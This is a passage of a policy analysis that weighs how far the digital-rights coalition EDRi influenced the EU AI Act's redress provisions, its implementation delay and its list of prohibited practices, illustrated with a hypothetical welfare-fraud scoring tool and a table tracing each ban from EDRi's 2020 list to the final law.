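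The coalition wrongly wrote that providers supplying these authorities would not have to register systems they had classified as not high-risk. Providers must register them, but in the non-public section and without saying which exception they used.

### Complaints and redress

EDRi wanted individuals and groups to be able to complain to bodies that already protect rights, such as data protection authorities, ombudsmen and equality bodies. Under the AI Act, complaints go to market surveillance authorities instead. For policing and migration, these must be data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, but in other areas they may have more experience with product safety than with discrimination.

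*Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, as published by Springlex (2024), allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain. An association is a legal person, so it can complain without first finding an individual victim. The final text therefore does not support the coalition's criticism that the Act did not let public interest organisations complain.

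The coalition had a stronger case when it called the procedure weak. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a decision or compensation. For these, Recital 170 refers to remedies in existing law. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, but these target businesses and would not normally help people harmed by the police or a welfare office.

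People also have a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This helps someone who loses a benefit, but not residents of a heavily patrolled district, because no decision is made about them individually.

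Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents produced under the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, they send their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

### The delay

The main duties for listed high-risk uses, including the impact assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay does not expressly cover the articles on registration and explanations, but these depend on the delayed rules that define high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce them before December 2027.

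Lawmakers justified the delay by noting that technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to set up the required authorities. Without standards, a provider would have to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or data quality, and might pay for unnecessary changes.

This is a reasonable argument for delaying providers' technical duties. It is a weaker argument for delaying the impact assessment, since a welfare office does not need a technical standard to describe whom its software will affect. The delay also leaves people without these protections while organisations continue to adopt AI.

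A provider that has already put a model on the market when the duties start can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. That deadline already existed, but the delay gives authorities another 16 months to acquire systems that qualify for it.

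The amendments also gave somewhat larger companies the lighter paperwork and lower maximum fines that small companies already had. EDRi had opposed exemptions based on size, citing the facial recognition company Clearview AI as proof that small firms can cause harm. These concessions do not exempt companies from the basic requirements, but they move the law further from what EDRi wanted.

### A welfare-fraud tool under both schemes

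Suppose a city buys software that learns from past investigations and gives every benefit recipient a fraud score. Officials then investigate the people with the highest scores and decide whether to stop their payments. The Dutch government used a comparable system, SyRI, until February 2020, when a court ruled in a case brought by civil society groups that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

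Under EDRi's scheme, the ban on AI that decides access to services on its own would not cover the tool, because officials make the final decision. But the city would first need evidence that the tool works, perhaps from a trial comparing it with random checks. It would also need some form of democratic approval, such as a review by a citizen board.

During design, the assessors would ask whether past investigations had concentrated on poor districts, since the software would learn to do the same. During testing, they could compare how often the software wrongly flagged people in different districts. The city would publish the results, and an independent body would check them. If the tool failed, the authorities could halt it, though EDRi's proposals set no threshold for how large a difference between districts would count as failure. Once the tool was in use, a tenants' association could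 complain to the equality body on behalf of a whole district.

Under the AI Act, the city would first have to make sure that the tool was not illegal social scoring, and then determine whether it was high-risk. The high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city might argue that its software only selects files for investigation. If a court accepted this, most of the safeguards would not apply, which is the kind of loophole Chander warned about.

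If the tool is high-risk, the provider must check its data for bias and reduce the risks. The city must complete the Article 27 assessment, register the tool publicly, have trained staff oversee it and tell recipients that it is in use. A recipient who loses a benefit can demand an explanation, and the tenants' association can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act does not require the city to look for bias, but it allows the city to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for that purpose if there is no other effective way.

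The city does not have to consult recipients, publish the full assessment or show that the tool catches more fraud than random checks. The GDPR applies throughout and would normally require a data protection impact assessment.

If the model first reaches the market in January 2028, the high-risk duties apply before the city can use it. If it was already on sale in November 2027 and its design has not changed significantly, the city can buy it in 2028 and wait until August 2030 to comply.

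## Did EDRi's work shape the list of prohibited practices?

The White Paper of February 2020 proposed no bans, and the Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained four. EDRi campaigned for bans in the months between and has claimed some of the credit. Its claim is most convincing for live facial recognition and much weaker for social scoring, which the Commission's advisers had already wanted to ban, and for manipulation, which was not on EDRi's 2020 list.

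### From the consultation to the proposal

More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. On 3 September 2020, Kilian Gross, a Commission official working on the new law, told a European Parliament committee that 28% of respondents wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. When asked whether the Commission might propose one, he said that "nothing is excluded", according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*.

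A ban had the support of 28% of respondents, which is substantial but not a majority. The figure does not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part. EDRi's guide to the questionnaire may have raised it.

On 12 January 2021, EDRi, 14 of its members and 47 other organisations sent an open letter to six commissioners. The signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the trade union federation UNI Europa. The letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), links to EDRi's recommendations of June 2020 and to its earlier paper on biometric surveillance.

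Their demands differed somewhat from Chander's list. They still wanted to prohibit biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, but they would accept a moratorium at borders until independent assessors had checked the technology against human rights standards. They asked for legal restrictions on AI in welfare, not necessarily a ban. They left out autonomous weapons and added tools that criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They also wanted the law to address the manipulation of human behaviour.

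By mid-March, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), about one in six, had written to the Commission in support. According to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), they wanted the law to allow bans on AI that is "incompatible with fundamental rights", the test EDRi had proposed in 2020. Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights* notes that they also asked for binding rules beyond high-risk AI, to cover both individual and collective harms. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs leading the effort, later became one of Parliament's two chief negotiators on the Act.

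Von der Leyen replied on 29 March. EDRi summarised her reply as promising mandatory rules for all high-risk AI and stronger measures for applications incompatible with fundamental rights. EDRi's test had thus passed from its paper to the MEPs and then to the Commission President, although a reply naturally repeats some wording from the letter it answers.

This exchange cannot explain why the Commission decided to include bans. In mid-April, the press obtained a January draft of the regulation that already contained an article on prohibited practices. The prohibitions covered manipulating people to their detriment, exploiting information or predictions about them, indiscriminate surveillance and social scoring, according to the BBC's *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society*. The Commission had therefore written a list of bans about two months before the MEPs' letter and at roughly the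 same time as the open letter. Only earlier pressure, including the 2020 paper and the consultation, could have influenced that decision.

The draft allowed public authorities to carry out the prohibited practices for public security. Chander told Tech Monitor that, because of this exception, the prohibitions were "not really bans". EDRi and 14 of its members made the same objection in a letter to von der Leyen, and complained that the list left out predictive policing and AI at borders. They also warned that two other articles could legalise biometric mass surveillance under conditions that governments could easily meet.

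EDRi's *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021) gives 20 April as the publication date of this letter. The Commission published its proposal the next day, so the letter came too late to change it. But the Commission had already revised the January text in two ways that EDRi wanted. It had removed the general exception for public security and moved live facial recognition by police from permitted uses to prohibited ones, with exceptions. It had also dropped the broad ban on indiscriminate surveillance.

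The proposal's four prohibitions covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and live remote identification by police. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited practices under the Draft AI Act* explains that companies that broke them could be fined up to €30 million, or in some cases more.

### EDRi's account of its influence

EDRi set out its case in *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses*, a review of its work on the proposal. It first points to the contrast between the White Paper and the proposal. The contrast is real, but it shows only that the Commission changed its mind while EDRi was campaigning and many others were lobbying.

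EDRi also lists phrases in the proposal that it regards as its own, such as "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces" and AI that may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination". This is weak evidence. The Commission had used "publicly accessible spaces" in its consultation questionnaire before EDRi published either of its 2020 papers. Most of the other phrases are very common or come from the parts of the proposal on high-risk systems, so they don't show where the bans came from.

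The best evidence is what officials reportedly said. According to EDRi, several Commission staff stated "publicly and privately" that Article 5 would not have existed without civil society's campaigning. A member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, reportedly said of NGOs' influence, "I would not have imagined this a year ago". These officials were in a position to know, but EDRi names none of them and benefits from the story, and officials have reasons to give generous credit to campaigners they will meet again.

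The remarks are also about civil society as a whole. In this connection, EDRi singles out only Reclaim Your Face, a campaign it ran with other groups for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The campaign included a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if it gathers a million signatures. Before the petition could start, the Commission had to confirm that it had the power to act on the subject. EDRi fairly considers this confirmation a public recognition of the EU's competence, but it did not commit the Commission to a ban. None of the reported remarks mentions the June 2020 recommendations.

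The Commission describes its preparatory work at the start of the *Impact Assessment*. It mentions the expert group, the consultation and "non-governmental organisations" in general, but not EDRi. This omission is little evidence that EDRi had no influence, because the passage does not credit any individual lobby group.

### Parliament lengthens the list

After April 2021, the decision passed to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. EDRi told them in August 2021 that the proposed bans were too narrow. It pointed out that the Commission itself had described the rules on live facial recognition as "specific restrictions and safeguards". Police could use the technology to look for suspects in any crime on a long list that included forging administrative documents. EDRi also thought the ban on social scoring would miss most systems like the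 Dutch SyRI, because the Commission seemed to have in mind a single score used for general purposes.

In November 2021, EDRi and eight other organisations drafted a joint statement, which 114 groups signed. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) reproduces it. The groups wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private companies, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those in a weak social or economic position. They asked lawmakers to prohibit remote biometric identification by anyone, whether live or from recordings. They also proposed new bans on emotion recognition, discriminatory biometric categorisation, crime prediction, and the profiling of migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum.

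Parliament accepted most of this in June 2023. Pop judged in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* that Parliament's amendments significantly improved the safeguards. The table traces each ban from EDRi's paper to the final law.

| Practice | EDRi's list, 2020 | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
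| Social scoring | Yes | Public authorities | Public and private | Public and private |
| Live facial recognition in public | Yes | Police, with exceptions | Everyone, no exceptions | Police, with exceptions |
| Predictive policing | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Emotion recognition | In essential services | No | Police, borders, work, education | Work, education |
| Biometric sorting by sensitive traits | In essential services | No | Yes | For some traits |
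| Indiscriminate collection of facial images | Not separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI in migration control | Yes | No | Emotion recognition only | No |

### Governments shorten it again

The last two columns differ mainly where police or border guards are involved. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) explain why in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, for which they analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to people who took part in the negotiations.

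In October 2023, Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia criticized extending the bans to law enforcement. France and six other countries wanted to let police use live facial recognition for more crimes, and Greece wanted to exempt prisons and border zones.

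The final trilogue, the last round of talks between the three institutions, began on 6 December 2023. One official recalled that negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after working all night on other subjects. Parliament kept some form of its new bans but gave up much of their application to the state. The MEP Alexandra Geese, who had helped to organise the letter of March 2021, told Computer Weekly that the Council had watered down the list in the final stages "and even after the final trilogue".

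### Did other lobbyists have more influence?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an EDRi affiliate, and two allied groups argue in ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) that industry lobbyists, police and security services had "great influence" on the Act, in contrast to groups defending fundamental rights. The ambassadors' documents support the claim about the police. Interior ministries did not need to lobby from outside, because their governments had votes in the Council.

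The evidence about industry lobbying relates to other parts of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. In a count during the final negotiations, the figure for MEPs' meetings on the Act was 66%. These figures measure access, not influence. According to the group's own research, the companies focused on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and on the rules for high-risk systems. They had less reason to fight over bans that mostly restricted the police.

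Academic research offers only indirect evidence of EDRi's influence. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the 2020 consultation from companies, NGOs, research institutes and others. All types of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements, though businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules. EDRi therefore cannot take much credit for the EU's choice of binding law. The study did not measure whether organisations got what they wanted.

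*Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024) concluded that NGOs have little say in technical negotiations but can influence policy by setting the agenda. This matches EDRi's experience, but the conclusion is based on only six interviews, all with people from civil society groups. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner) notes that there is little empirical work on these groups' role in making the Act.

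Lake (2026) offers a different explanation for why some demands succeed. In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake compared the consultation with the final Act and found that ideas expressed as workable rules survived better than broad statements of principle. This might explain why the Commission replaced a ban on "indiscriminate surveillance" with one on a specific police technology. It does not explain why the Act bans emotion recognition in offices but not at borders, since lawmakers could have drafted either ban just as easily. The better explanation for that difference is that governments wanted to keep the technology at borders.

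### The bans one by one

EDRi probably influenced the ban on **live facial recognition**. The officials' remarks are mainly about its Reclaim Your Face campaign, and the Commission tightened its text between January and April 2021, while the campaign was under way. By 10 May, von der Leyen was defending a ban in principle. But EDRi did not originate the idea. The Commission had considered a temporary ban in January 2020, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, supported a moratorium that June. Most likely, the campaign and its allies revived an idea that the Commission had dropped. The exceptions to the ban show the limits of their influence. Reclaim Your Face and the paper of May 2020 deserve more of the credit than the recommendations published in June.

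For the ban on **social scoring**, the Commission could draw on its own High-Level Expert Group, which had listed citizen scoring as a critical concern in April 2019 and recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring two months later. The EDRi network had some part in this through Access Now's seat on the panel. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry representatives dominated the group, which suggests that a ban was not very controversial. The ban was later extended to private companies, as the coalition had demanded. This met little resistance because the governments had accepted it in their own position by December 2022.

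The 2020 paper cannot have directly inspired the bans on **manipulation**. The open letter of January 2021 does mention the subject, but the Commission's draft from the same month already included it. The coalition may have helped extend protection to socially or economically vulnerable people, another change that the governments accepted early.

EDRi claimed that its coalition had "a concrete impact" on the 2021 proposal's treatment of predictive policing. This is hard to accept as a claim about the bans, because the Commission did not ban predictive policing and instead classed some of these systems as high-risk. The coalition's influence is easier to see in 2023, when Parliament added a ban that the coalition had requested. Even then, EDRi was one of several sources of pressure. Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, helped draft the November 2021 statement, and Parliament had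 warned of "grave misuse" of predictive policing before the open letter, which quoted the warning.

On **emotion recognition and sensitive traits**, data protection authorities were at least as important as EDRi. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for bans on most emotion recognition and on biometric sorting by traits such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. They also called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. EDRi repeated that last demand in almost the same words in August, so on this point the regulators influenced EDRi. Regulators have legal authority and no campaign to promote, which probably made these demands easier for MEPs to adopt.

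The November 2021 statement did not demand a ban on collecting facial images indiscriminately. By the time Parliament adopted one, authorities in Italy, Greece and France had each fined Clearview AI €20 million for building a database of such images. Several EDRi members had filed complaints against the company in 2021, so the network may have contributed more to the ban through these cases than through its position papers.

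EDRi had the least success on migration. It asked for limits on AI at borders in June 2020 and again in January, April, August and November 2021. The Commission never proposed a ban. Parliament added only one, on emotion recognition by border guards, and the governments had it removed.
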